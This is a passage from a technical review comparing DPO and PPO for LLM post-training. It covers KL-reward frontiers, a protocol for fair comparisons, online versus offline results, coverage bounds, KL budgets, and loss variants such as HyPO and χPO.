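*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) has the most careful treatment of chance. It studies which pairs are most worth labeling when labels are expensive, and trains DPO on only 175 pairs. In one experiment, the researchers chose 175 prompts from 1,000 candidates. In another, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. They plotted only the final model for each of seven β values from 0.05 to 5. They repeated the whole process, including generating the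 data and training the model, 30 times for the first experiment and 80 times for the second.

DPO had a better frontier on the chosen pairs than on arbitrary ones, although the loss, the β values and the number of labels were the same. The frontier therefore depends on the data as well as the method. If two groups publish different DPO frontiers on IMDb, differences in their preference pairs may be the reason.

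| Study | DPO β values | What one point on the plot represents |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 | A checkpoint, every 100 steps |
| Amini and colleagues | 14 values from 0.1 to 5 | One set of samples from a trained model, two sets per model |
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.1 | A checkpoint, every 100 steps |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.025 to 1 | A converged model, averaged over 10 sets of samples |
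| Han and colleagues | Seven values from 0.05 to 5 | Final models, averaged over 30 or 80 complete reruns |

Some comparisons on this task don't report the KL. *Cal-DPO* (2024) reports the reward and the perplexity of each method's text under GPT-2, which is lower when GPT-2 assigns the text a higher probability. PPO, DPO and the paper's own method all raised the reward, and the paper's method did best on both measures. But low perplexity doesn't imply a low KL, because a model that wrote the same fluent sentence every time would have low perplexity and a very large KL.

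### A protocol for a fair frontier

These experiments suggest some rules for comparing methods.

1. Use one KL estimator for every method, with the same held-out prompts, sampling temperature and length cap. Mixing per-token KLs, which Rafailov and colleagues use, with log-ratios, which Han and colleagues use, would give the methods different amounts of noise. The KL in PPO's training logs comes from training prompts and may be per token, so it shouldn't go on the plot.
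2. Keep the gold reward out of training. It can label the pairs, where it stands in for human judges, and score the final samples. If a method trains on the scores themselves, as PPO-GT and ODPO do, the plot should mark it as having extra information.
3. Give every method the same tuning effort, for example the same number of trial runs, and report that number. Four values of β against four target KLs looks equal, but it isn't if one method also had ten rounds of hyperparameter changes.
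4. Train several models from different seeds at each setting. Sampling twice from one model measures only the sampling noise. If the seeds also change the preference data, as in the experiments by Han and colleagues, the error bars cover that source of variation too.
5. Plot checkpoints and final models separately. A frontier of checkpoints shows what a developer could get by measuring reward and KL throughout training and stopping at the right time. A frontier of final models shows what a developer gets by choosing a setting and letting the run finish.
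6. Report the average response length and the KL per token as well as per response.
7. Report runs that collapsed or never converged.
8. Compare methods only at KLs that both reached.

If one method has more checkpoints than another, noise alone can make it look better. If each model's measured reward has a standard error of 0.02 and all the models near some KL are equally good, the highest-scoring of 10 will look about 0.03 better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 40 about 0.04 better. A method with 40 checkpoints would therefore look about 0.01 better than an equally good method with 10. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best checkpoints on one set of prompts and scoring them again on another.

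### An example in which the ranking reverses

The following numbers are invented. Researchers train methods A and B at four settings each and average the reward and KL of the final models over several seeds.

| Method A: KL (nats) | Method A: reward | Method B: KL (nats) | Method B: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 16 | 0.91 |

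If the researchers compared only the best scores, B would win by 0.91 to 0.85. But B needed 16 nats to reach 0.91, and A has no model beyond 10. Both methods have results between 2 and 10 nats, so the comparison has to stay in that range. Drawing straight lines between neighboring points gives the rewards at equal KL:

| KL (nats) | Method A | Method B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.660 | +0.060 |
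| 4 | 0.800 | 0.780 | +0.020 |
| 6 | 0.840 | 0.830 | +0.010 |
| 8 | 0.845 | 0.880 | −0.035 |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.888 | −0.038 |

The lines cross at about 6.4 nats. A is better for a developer who wants to stay close to the reference, and B is better for one who can accept 8 nats or more. This pattern could arise if A optimizes efficiently but its learned reward becomes unreliable far from the reference, while B wastes some KL at first but has a more accurate learned reward.

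If each reward has a standard error of 0.01, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.014. A's lead at 2 nats and B's lead at 8 and 10 nats would be larger than chance usually produces, but the differences at 4 and 6 nats would not. The researchers could fairly claim that A is better near 2 nats and B is better from about 8, with no clear ranking in between.

Response length can move the crossing point. Suppose A's responses average 40 tokens and B's average 60. Per token, A's KLs are 0.025, 0.075, 0.15 and 0.25 nats, and B's are 0.033, 0.067, 0.133 and 0.267. The lines now cross at 0.05 nats per token, which is 2 nats per response for A and 3 for B. At 0.067 nats per token, B leads 0.78 to 0.76, although A led up to 6.4 nats in the per-response comparison.

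## DPO and PPO compared at equal KL

DPO got higher reward than PPO at equal KL on the 2023 sentiment task, but in most later comparisons, methods that train on new samples from the model did better. Few of those comparisons measured KL, and without it, a higher score may only mean that the model moved further from the reference.

Online methods such as PPO train on responses the current model has just generated, while offline methods such as DPO train on a fixed dataset.

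### The same loss, online and offline

In the most careful study at equal KL, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues trained models with IPO's squared loss rather than DPO or PPO. This loss works on labeled pairs from any source, so they could switch from dataset pairs to fresh pairs without changing anything else. PPO has no natural offline version because it needs on-policy samples.

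The study covered four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' responses. As in the T5 sweep, an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabeled each dataset and served as the ground truth. The offline version trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online version used the same labels to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then judged pairs of responses that the policy wrote during training.

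The researchers estimated each checkpoint's KL on 256 training prompts. They also measured how often the 11-billion-parameter model preferred the checkpoint's responses to those of a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts.

For both versions, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew, as in the DPO sweeps. At a given KL, the online version generally had a higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four tasks. The gap was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. The offline version did worse even though it was tuned more. Its points came from a sweep over three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, while the online version used one fixed configuration.

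The target margin in the loss is unclear. It is printed as β/2, so a larger β would let the model move further, but the paper describes a larger β as stronger regularization. That description fits a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at the default β of 0.1.

### Explanations that failed

Online training may simply cover a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved about 128,000 pairs from an online run and trained the offline version on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Training on them in shuffled order gave results little better than the original dataset did, except on Chatbot Arena, where the offline version came much closer to the online one. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt the results.

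Coverage alone therefore can't explain the gap under this loss. The gap seems to depend on whether the pairs come from roughly the current model. That fits the calculation in the third section, where the gradient of the squared margin equals the gradient of the KL only for pairs sampled from the current policy. Online IPO therefore penalizes the real KL, but after shuffling, the penalty applies to responses the model wrote at other stages of training.

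Another possible cause is poor data. The researchers built a dataset in which both responses in every pair came from the final online policy, which had a high win rate. The offline policy trained on it improved only slightly on the reference. They treat this as a failure of existing theory, which they read as predicting an improvement on whatever policy wrote the data. But the exact solution reweights the reference, not the policy that wrote the data. And comparing two excellent responses doesn't show whether either is better than an ordinary one, because raising both their probabilities by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged.

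A more accurate preference model might also help the online version. The separate preference models classified 70–90% of pairs correctly on their training data, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But a policy's accuracy on dataset pairs didn't predict the quality of its responses. The online policies classified those pairs no better than chance and still produced better responses.

The loss and the size of the model might also explain the gap. When the researchers replaced IPO with plain supervised training on the better response of each pair, the gap remained on most tasks. But shuffled online data did about as well as online training with this loss, so coverage explains more of the gap than it does with IPO. The gap narrowed slowly as the policy grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters, but it did not close.

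Pairing responses that the reference was likely to write did help. Datasets in which at least one response per pair came from the reference gave a better trade-off than datasets in which both came from later checkpoints. Offline training starts at the reference, so such pairs are at least partly on-policy early in training.

Tang and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to DPO. That seems likely, but their runs don't show how large the gap between DPO and PPO would be.

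### DPO's extra solutions

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove that, given the same preference data, every exact RLHF solution also minimizes the DPO loss, but some DPO minimizers are not RLHF solutions.

The first half holds because fitting a policy with the DPO loss is the same as fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model. So if a reward model fits the labels as well as possible, its optimal policy has the lowest possible DPO loss.

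For the second half, the paper gives a counterexample similar to the second section's example of a response that nobody compared. The reference policy assigns probability 0.5 to each of the first two responses and 0 to the third, and the only label ranks the first above the second. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) then has the same DPO loss as (1, 0, 0), but RLHF can't produce (0.1, 0, 0.9).

Like the infinite-KL result, this argument depends on a reference probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference instead gives the third response a probability of 10^(−40). No label involves this response, so a reward model can score it 93.6·β above the first response and still fit the data perfectly. Exact RLHF on that reward gives the third response 90% of the probability. At β = 0.1, the required reward gap is only 9.4. Without a limit on the learned reward, RLHF can reach the same bad policies as DPO.

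In a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though nobody had compared that response with any other. PPO's reward model also overrated some uncompared responses, but the KL penalty kept the policy from moving to them.

The paper's tests on language models favor PPO over DPO:

| Task and model | Measure | Reference | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
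|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Programming contests, Code Llama 34B | Problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO alternates between training and collecting new pairs from the latest model. It matched PPO on safety, although its responses were less helpful.

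The programming contest result looks like extreme drift. The DPO pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not written by the model, and after one epoch the model often wrote meaningless code. But these comparisons give rewards, win rates and pass rates without the KL, so they don't show whether PPO would do better at equal KL.

The PPO setup also complicates the question, because the best version penalized drift from a moving average of recent models instead of the fixed reference. Its total drift could therefore exceed what its KL penalty measured. Xu and colleagues found that this change improved results, particularly on hard programming problems, because a fixed reference held the model back.

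### DPO and PPO with measured KL

*REBEL* (2024), which introduces a regression-based reinforcement learning method, reports the KL for both DPO and PPO. Each value is an average over three seeds, using Pythia models on the TL;DR summarization data.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Learned reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 |
| 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 |
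| 1.4B | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| 2.8B | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |

The 1.4B rows are close to a comparison at equal KL. PPO's win rate is 9 points higher than DPO's, about seven times the standard error of the difference between seeds. Iterative DPO closes half the gap.

In the 2.8B rows, PPO has a higher win rate than DPO at less than half the KL, but this doesn't show how DPO would do at 27 nats. DPO at 64 nats may be past the peak of its curve, and a larger β or an earlier stop might have given a better model. The learned reward doesn't help detect this, since DPO has the highest reward in the 2.8B group but the lowest win rate.

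The comparison also depends on the implementation. Song and colleagues followed much of the same setup in their own DPO runs. At 2.8B, their DPO model reached a similar KL of 69 nats but won only 44.4% of comparisons, about 9 points below the DPO model in *REBEL*. That difference is as large as the gap between DPO and PPO at 1.4B, so comparisons within a single paper are more trustworthy than comparisons across papers. *REBEL* reports win rates of 77.6% for PPO and 68.4% for DPO at 6.9B, but this comparison needs the same caution because the PPO figure comes from another paper and the table gives no KL.

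### Why coverage matters more for DPO

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the gap. They measure a policy's regret, the amount by which its penalized reward J falls short of the best possible J under the true reward r*.

Let r̂ be the learned reward, meaning the reward model in RLHF or the implicit reward in DPO. Let π̂ be the policy that is optimal for r̂, and let e = r* − r̂ be the error for each response. Under r̂, the policy π̂ scores at least as well as π*. The KL penalties don't depend on which reward is in the objective, so they cancel, and what remains is

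J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_(π*)[e] − E_(π̂)[e].

The regret therefore depends on the errors for responses that the two policies write. Training controls the errors only for responses like those in the data. Suppose the data come from the reference and the mean squared error there is ε. If a policy writes no response more than C times as often as the reference does, its own mean squared error is at most C·ε. Applying this to both policies gives

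J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2·√(C·ε).

Song and colleagues use a slightly looser argument, so their bound has C in place of √C.

The two methods differ in which policies C has to cover. DPO could return any policy, so C must be large enough for all of them. If the rarest response has a reference probability of 10^(−40), then C is 10^40. RLHF's on-policy penalty keeps its policy within a certain KL of the reference, so its bound needs to cover only the policies in that KL ball, and C can be much smaller.

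If every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′, an exact RLHF solution has a KL of at most 2R′/β, by the argument in the first section. DPO has no comparable bound, because nothing limits its implicit reward on responses outside the dataset.

C can be large even when the KL is bounded. If a policy has a KL of 2 nats from the reference and gives one response 10% of the time, it can give that response up to about e^20, or 485 million, times as often as the reference does. Song and colleagues point out this problem and also assume that C is reasonably small within the ball.

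For exact RLHF, the formula for the optimal policy gives a more direct bound. No response can become more than e^(2R′/β) times as likely as it is under the reference. The table assumes that true and learned rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the rarest response has a reference probability of 10^(−40). Its last column gives the root-mean-square reward error that would guarantee a regret of at most 0.1.

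| β | Largest possible C under RLHF | Reward error needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.0068 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 2.3 × 10^(−6) |
| 0.02 | 10^40 | 5 × 10^(−22) |

The last row applies to DPO at every β. RLHF has a useful guarantee at β = 1 but effectively none at β = 0.02, because e^(2R′/β) then exceeds 10^40. RLHF's theoretical advantage therefore depends on how large β is relative to the range of the learned reward. These are worst-case bounds, and both methods usually do far better.

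The assumption that rewards are bounded fails if developers leave the reward model's output unclipped, since a neural network can give strange text an extremely high score. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's KL could then be unbounded too, although they consider this unrealistic because developers normally clip or normalize rewards. Even with rewards bounded to ±0.92, RLHF at β = 0.02 can give half of its probability to a response that the reference model would write once in 10^40 samples. The guarantee of bounded KL also doesn't apply to PPO runs that have no KL penalty or that penalize drift from a moving reference, as the best version by Xu and colleagues does.

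### What fresh labels add

Online training can also improve the training data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of DPO that repeatedly samples pairs from the current model, has them labeled, and trains on the new batch. Each round moves the model closer to the exact RLHF solution, so the next batch contains more of the responses that solution favors, and learning speeds up.

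The theory assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a policy with a simple linear form that can represent the exact solution. Leaving out constants, reaching an error of δ takes about C·log(1/δ) labeled pairs with fresh sampling, where C measures how poorly the data can cover the target. Offline learning from the reference's responses takes at least C/δ² pairs in the worst case. With C = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, fresh sampling needs about 30,000 pairs and offline learning about 4 million. Because labels are noisy, once the samples cover the target well, more labels reduce the error only at the usual slow rate.

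The offline limit applies to any method that learns preferences from a fixed set of labels, including the reward model in standard PPO. The theory therefore supports collecting new labels during training, not choosing PPO over DPO. In most comparisons, PPO's reward model was trained on the same labels as DPO, so PPO's advantage there must come from something other than new labels.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (September 2026) trained models to turn conversation into audio settings in a strict format, using DPO and GRPO at β values of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. On prompts unlike the training data, DPO models often broke the format at low β, while GRPO models always followed it, even with no KL penalty at β = 0. GRPO's reward gave −1 for any formatting error, so training corrected the model as soon as it drifted.

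The sweep has two weaknesses as evidence about drift. It measures how often the output had the correct format, not the KL. Also, the standard DPO loss is constant at β = 0 and can't train a model, so that setting gives no evidence about how far DPO drifts.

Offline methods may still have room to improve. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) analyzes updates that combine a reward with a KL penalty but train on old data. At the exact RLHF solution, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt. The update depends on the difference between this quantity and its average over the recorded responses, so it is zero once the model reaches the solution.

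Their guarantee for this update requires data that cover every policy, much as DPO's does. They then show that if the average is shifted by a constant, data that cover a single good policy can be enough. A shift that gives all recorded responses some extra weight acts like a little supervised fine-tuning on them. This would counteract the movement of probability to unseen text, which the DPO loss doesn't measure.

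### When the reward model or the data explain the gap

Some differences between DPO and PPO have little to do with KL control. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) compares the two methods by penalized reward at the same β, with unlimited data. If the policy network is too limited to represent the optimal policy but the reward model is accurate, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO, which samples fresh pairs, doesn't always close the gap. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are limited in the same way, DPO and RLHF perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

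The experiments tested these cases with GPT-2-large on safety data. RLHF did better when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when the reward model was weakened by training only its last layers. The objective was the same in both cases, so the winner depended on which network was weakened.

Shi and colleagues also use this to explain why DPO beat PPO on the IMDb sentiment task, where PPO's reward model was fairly weak. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the PPO runs trained on the true sentiment scores.

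They argue that DPO usually has the harder learning problem. A reward model only needs to score a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token according to how good the possible endings are. In a two-token example, they prove that a reward model can need fewer samples when only a few features of a response matter. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, the advantage is a factor of about 2.4, ignoring constants. The proof gives this advantage only to a reward estimator that would take a lot of computation. For the estimator that takes less, the guarantee is no better than DPO's in the range where they prove DPO's limit. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, reward models learned preferences more accurately than DPO when data were scarce.

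*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) also credits much of iterative DPO's advantage to its separate preference model. Zhang's method trains such a model first, then trains the policy offline to match its preference probabilities. It performs about as well as iterative DPO and takes about 42% less training time. The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues seems to contradict Zhang's explanation, since a separate preference model labeled their data too and the offline version still performed worse. The difference may be that Zhang's policy learns from probabilities, which give every pair a finite best margin, while Tang's learned only which response was preferred.

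The largest direct comparison of DPO and PPO on ordinary benchmarks shows a small gap between them. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with each method on the same five datasets and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
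| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, though the two were practically equal on HH-RLHF and Nectar. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets.

The gains behind the average were also uneven. PPO was 2.3 points better on safety, but all of that came from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On each of the other four datasets, the two safety scores were within a point of each other. PPO was 2.9 points better on coding and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The table gives no KL values, so DPO and PPO may have moved different distances from the reference, and this comparison doesn't test them at equal KL either.

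Better reward models helped PPO unevenly. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model for UltraFeedback with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. A reward model trained on a larger mixture of datasets scored much higher on a reward-model benchmark but produced a slightly worse policy on average.

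On-policy sampling may also matter more than the choice between PPO and DPO. *Humanline* (2025) summarizes earlier results in which online DPO closed much of the gap with PPO, and PPO restricted to static data performed about as well as ordinary DPO.

PPO needs a reward model and a value network, and it has to generate new responses throughout training, which is usually slow. It is also easy to set up badly. Xu and colleagues found that PPO with a batch size of 64 lowered a 34-billion-parameter coding model's pass rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. With a larger batch and two other changes, the pass rate rose to 44.4%. If DPO outperformed a PPO baseline like the first one, that would be weak evidence that DPO is the better method.

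## Keeping the KL within a budget

PPO trains on the model's own responses, so developers can measure the KL during training. They can also keep the KL within a chosen limit with DPO, but this takes anywhere from a few thousand extra samples to new labels for every round of training.

### Stopping at a measured KL

The simplest method is to monitor the KL during training without changing the loss. Every few hundred steps, the developer saves a checkpoint, samples from it and estimates the KL. Training stops when the estimate exceeds the budget, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint within the budget. Sampling one response to each of 256 prompts at ten checkpoints takes 2,560 responses, a small number compared with a training set of tens of thousands of pairs.

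The KL estimate is noisy, so the stopping rule needs a safety margin. If the standard error is 0.94 nats and the budget is 10, an estimate below about 8.5 gives 95% confidence that the true KL is within the budget. It is also sensible to measure the selected checkpoint again on new prompts, because it looked best partly by luck. The result applies only to that checkpoint's average KL on that kind of prompt.

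A KL budget limits a model's total drift only if the reference stays fixed. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a method that estimates the KL over the latest 100 batches, checks it every 100 steps, and makes the current model the new reference when the KL passes a threshold. This keeps the log-ratios small, but it also resets the measurement, so the total drift from the original reference can keep growing.

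If each round is solved exactly, it multiplies the odds between two responses by another factor of exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), so five rounds at β = 0.5 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. In the first section's three-response example, the KL from the original reference rises from 0.69 nats after one round to 2.30 after five, although no single round moves the policy more than 0.69 nats from that round's own reference.

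### How large the budget should be

The best budget depends on how much preference data there is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models the true rewards of possible responses as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within K nats of the reference can then raise its average reward by at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

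where p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. It stands for how far the comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

The formula includes K because picking the best of e^K responses takes a KL of roughly K nats. It includes log(2pM) because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only a share p of them suits the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so moving further than about log(2pM) nats can't bring a reliable gain.

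| Comparisons | Useful KL if p = 1 (nats) | Largest gain | Useful KL if p = 0.01 (nats) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ | 3.0 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.4σ | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9σ | 7.6 | 3.9σ |

Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats. The table shows upper limits. When p = 1, the paper's strategy for approaching them needs only about half as many nats.

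The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used these smaller models to pick the best of up to 8,192 reference responses, which corresponds to a KL of at most 8 nats. The highest true reward closely followed √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation, compared with 72% to 80% for √M. A plain log M fitted nearly as well. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the responses by their exponentiated scores instead of picking the best.

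These fits support the formula for the size of the gain but don't test the KL at which the gain peaks, and the researchers didn't train any policies. Some of a trained model's KL comes from changes in wording that don't affect the reward, so its quality may peak at a higher KL than the formula suggests. PPO got its good results on TL;DR at 27 to 29 nats, while the formula gives at most 12 for the 92,000 preferences in that dataset. The formula is therefore a better guide to how the budget should grow with more data than to how large it should be. A developer can find the budget for one dataset by measuring quality at several checkpoints, then add about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

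If the KL at which true reward peaks is uncertain, a budget that is too small is safer than one that is too large. On the overoptimization curve of Gao and colleagues, going far past that KL loses much more true reward than stopping at half of it.

### Why one stopping time can't suit every pair

Early stopping also has a weakness whatever the budget. Fisch and colleagues analyze a simple model that draws each token independently and has one logit per token. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "soup", "is", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first. The preferred response is "the soup is good" and the rejected one is "the soup is bad".

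The two responses differ in one word, so DPO raises the logit of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. The model can't restrict the change to the end of the sentence.

| Pair margin (nats) | "the soup is good" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 0.007% | 57% |

The preferred response's probability rises slightly at first and then falls almost to zero. Fisch and colleagues show that this happens fastest when the two responses are nearly identical. Stopping training early enough for those pairs will underfit the pairs whose responses differ more. The effect should be weaker in real language models, which can tell the end of a sentence from the beginning, but a single stopping time still has to serve all pairs.

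### Penalizing the KL on new samples

A penalty acts throughout training, so the developer doesn't have to catch the right moment to stop. Song and colleagues call their version hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs.
2. Take prompts from the same dataset and have the current model write a response to each. Nobody labels these responses.
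3. Compute each response's log-ratio, treat it as a constant, and multiply it by the response's log-probability. The gradient of the average is an estimate of the gradient of the KL.
4. Update the model on the DPO loss plus λ times this average.

HyPO needs no reward model or value network, but it has to generate text at every step. Song and colleagues start from the constraint KL ≤ 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest learned reward in RLHF. Because R′ is unknown for DPO, they replace the constraint with a penalty and tune its weight, λ.

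The penalty limits the KL where the DPO loss is flat. In the second section's example, where response C is never compared, a large family of policies has exactly the same DPO loss, but their KLs range from 0.13 to more than 80 nats. Adding even a very small multiple of the KL to the loss gives the policy that almost never writes C the lowest total, and it hardly changes the preference between A and B.

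The third section's approximation near the reference suggests a starting value for λ. If the pairs come from the current model, the gradient of the DPO loss is about −(β/2) times the gradient of E_π[r] − β·KL. Adding λ·KL to the loss changes the KL coefficient from β to

β + 2λ/β.

At β = 0.05, a λ of 0.001 raises the coefficient to 0.09 and a λ of 0.01 raises it to 0.45. Because λ is divided by β, the same λ is a much stronger penalty at small β.

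Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR with Pythia models, using one pass through the preference data and summaries of at most 53 tokens. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments. The numbers are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
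| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

HyPO had a lower KL and a higher win rate than DPO at both sizes. The difference in win rate is about twice its standard error at 1.4B and more than five times at 2.8B. HyPO's KL on validation prompts also stayed below DPO's when the 2.8B models were trained for five epochs instead of one.

The comparison doesn't show whether DPO would have done as well with a larger β or if training had stopped earlier. HyPO's KL was also still large, at 49 nats over 53 tokens, or almost a nat per token. In *REBEL*, the 1.4B PPO model won 51.7% at 29 nats, about five points more than HyPO at a similar KL, although the two results come from different papers. Controlling the KL therefore seems to close only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

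HyPO's results on general chat were mixed. Song and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. HyPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

A fixed λ doesn't hold the KL to any particular number. *ARES* (2025), which introduces a reinforcement learning method for models that reason about images and text, sets a budget δ and adjusts the multiplier during training. A moving average tracks the KL, and a standard rule for the multiplier is

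λ ← max(0, λ + η·(KL − δ)),

where η is a small step size. The penalty grows while the KL is above budget and shrinks while it is below. HyPO already generates the samples this rule needs, so a developer could add it at almost no cost. No results exist for that combination with DPO in the work of Song and colleagues, who tuned λ by hand.

### Supervised training on the reference's own responses

The forward KL averages over responses from the reference, which never changes, so a developer can generate these responses once before training. Minimizing the forward KL is the same as supervised fine-tuning on those responses. Fisch and colleagues add γ·KL(π_ref‖π) to the DPO loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

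With one label per pair, this term gives the loss a finite minimum. Suppose the reference writes A and B equally often, the only label prefers A, and β = 1. The combined loss is lowest when

π(A) = (1 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

At γ = 0.1 the model writes A 95% of the time, a margin of 3.0 nats, while plain DPO would keep increasing the margin without limit. In Fisch and colleagues' interpretation, adding the term makes the loss favor the policy with the best worst-case performance across all implicit rewards that fit the preferences almost as well as possible.

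Limiting forward KL does little to stop the model from moving probability to unseen text, however. In the example with response C, moving 10% of the probability to C adds about 0.1 nats to the forward KL and about 9 nats to the reverse KL. Another limitation, noted by Agarwal and colleagues, is that a supervised term helps only if the policy the developer wants is near the reference.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that the supervised term can fail altogether. Their example has four responses, shown here for a dataset of 100 comparisons:

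| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reward the model may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | 49% | 0 | 0 |

About 13% of datasets of this size contain neither rare response. The true and false rewards then fit the data equally well, and training may return the false one. If it does, the DPO policy at β = 0.1 writes the bad response 60% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26.

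The supervised term doesn't help because the policy class in this example contains only two policies at each β, one for each reward. The two rare responses have the same reference probability, so swapping them leaves the forward KL unchanged. Raising β reduces the damage, but it also weakens the useful preference for the safe response. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no value of β works.

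Because of the same symmetry, a reverse-KL penalty can't separate the two policies either. The example therefore depends on a model that can represent very few policies. Earlier guarantees for the supervised term required the opposite, a class that includes every blend of its members. Language models fall between these extremes, so those guarantees don't cover them. So developers can't count on the supervised term in general, but the example doesn't show that the term is useless in practice.

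### Changing the loss

Some methods change the loss itself, without the sampling or the extra term. The simplest choice is IPO's squared loss. In summarization runs by Agarwal and colleagues, it kept the margins small and the model stable, while DPO's logistic loss led to collapse.

Their theory attributes the difference to curvature, because their bound on how far the trained policy can be from the ideal one loosens as the loss gets flatter. They estimated that, by the end of training, the curvature was 2 for the squared loss and about 0.0007 for the logistic loss, so a tiny remaining error in the logistic loss can correspond to a very large error in the policy. They didn't measure the KL from the reference, and the squared loss has no effect on responses outside the dataset, so the bounded margins are only indirect evidence of a bounded KL.

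Huang and colleagues change the way DPO turns probabilities into rewards. Let z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO uses β·log z as the implicit reward of a response. Their method, χPO, uses

β·(z + log z),

and otherwise keeps the DPO loss, except that it caps each difference in implicit reward. The function z + log z is called the link function. For z far below 1 it behaves like log z, and for z far above 1 it behaves like z.

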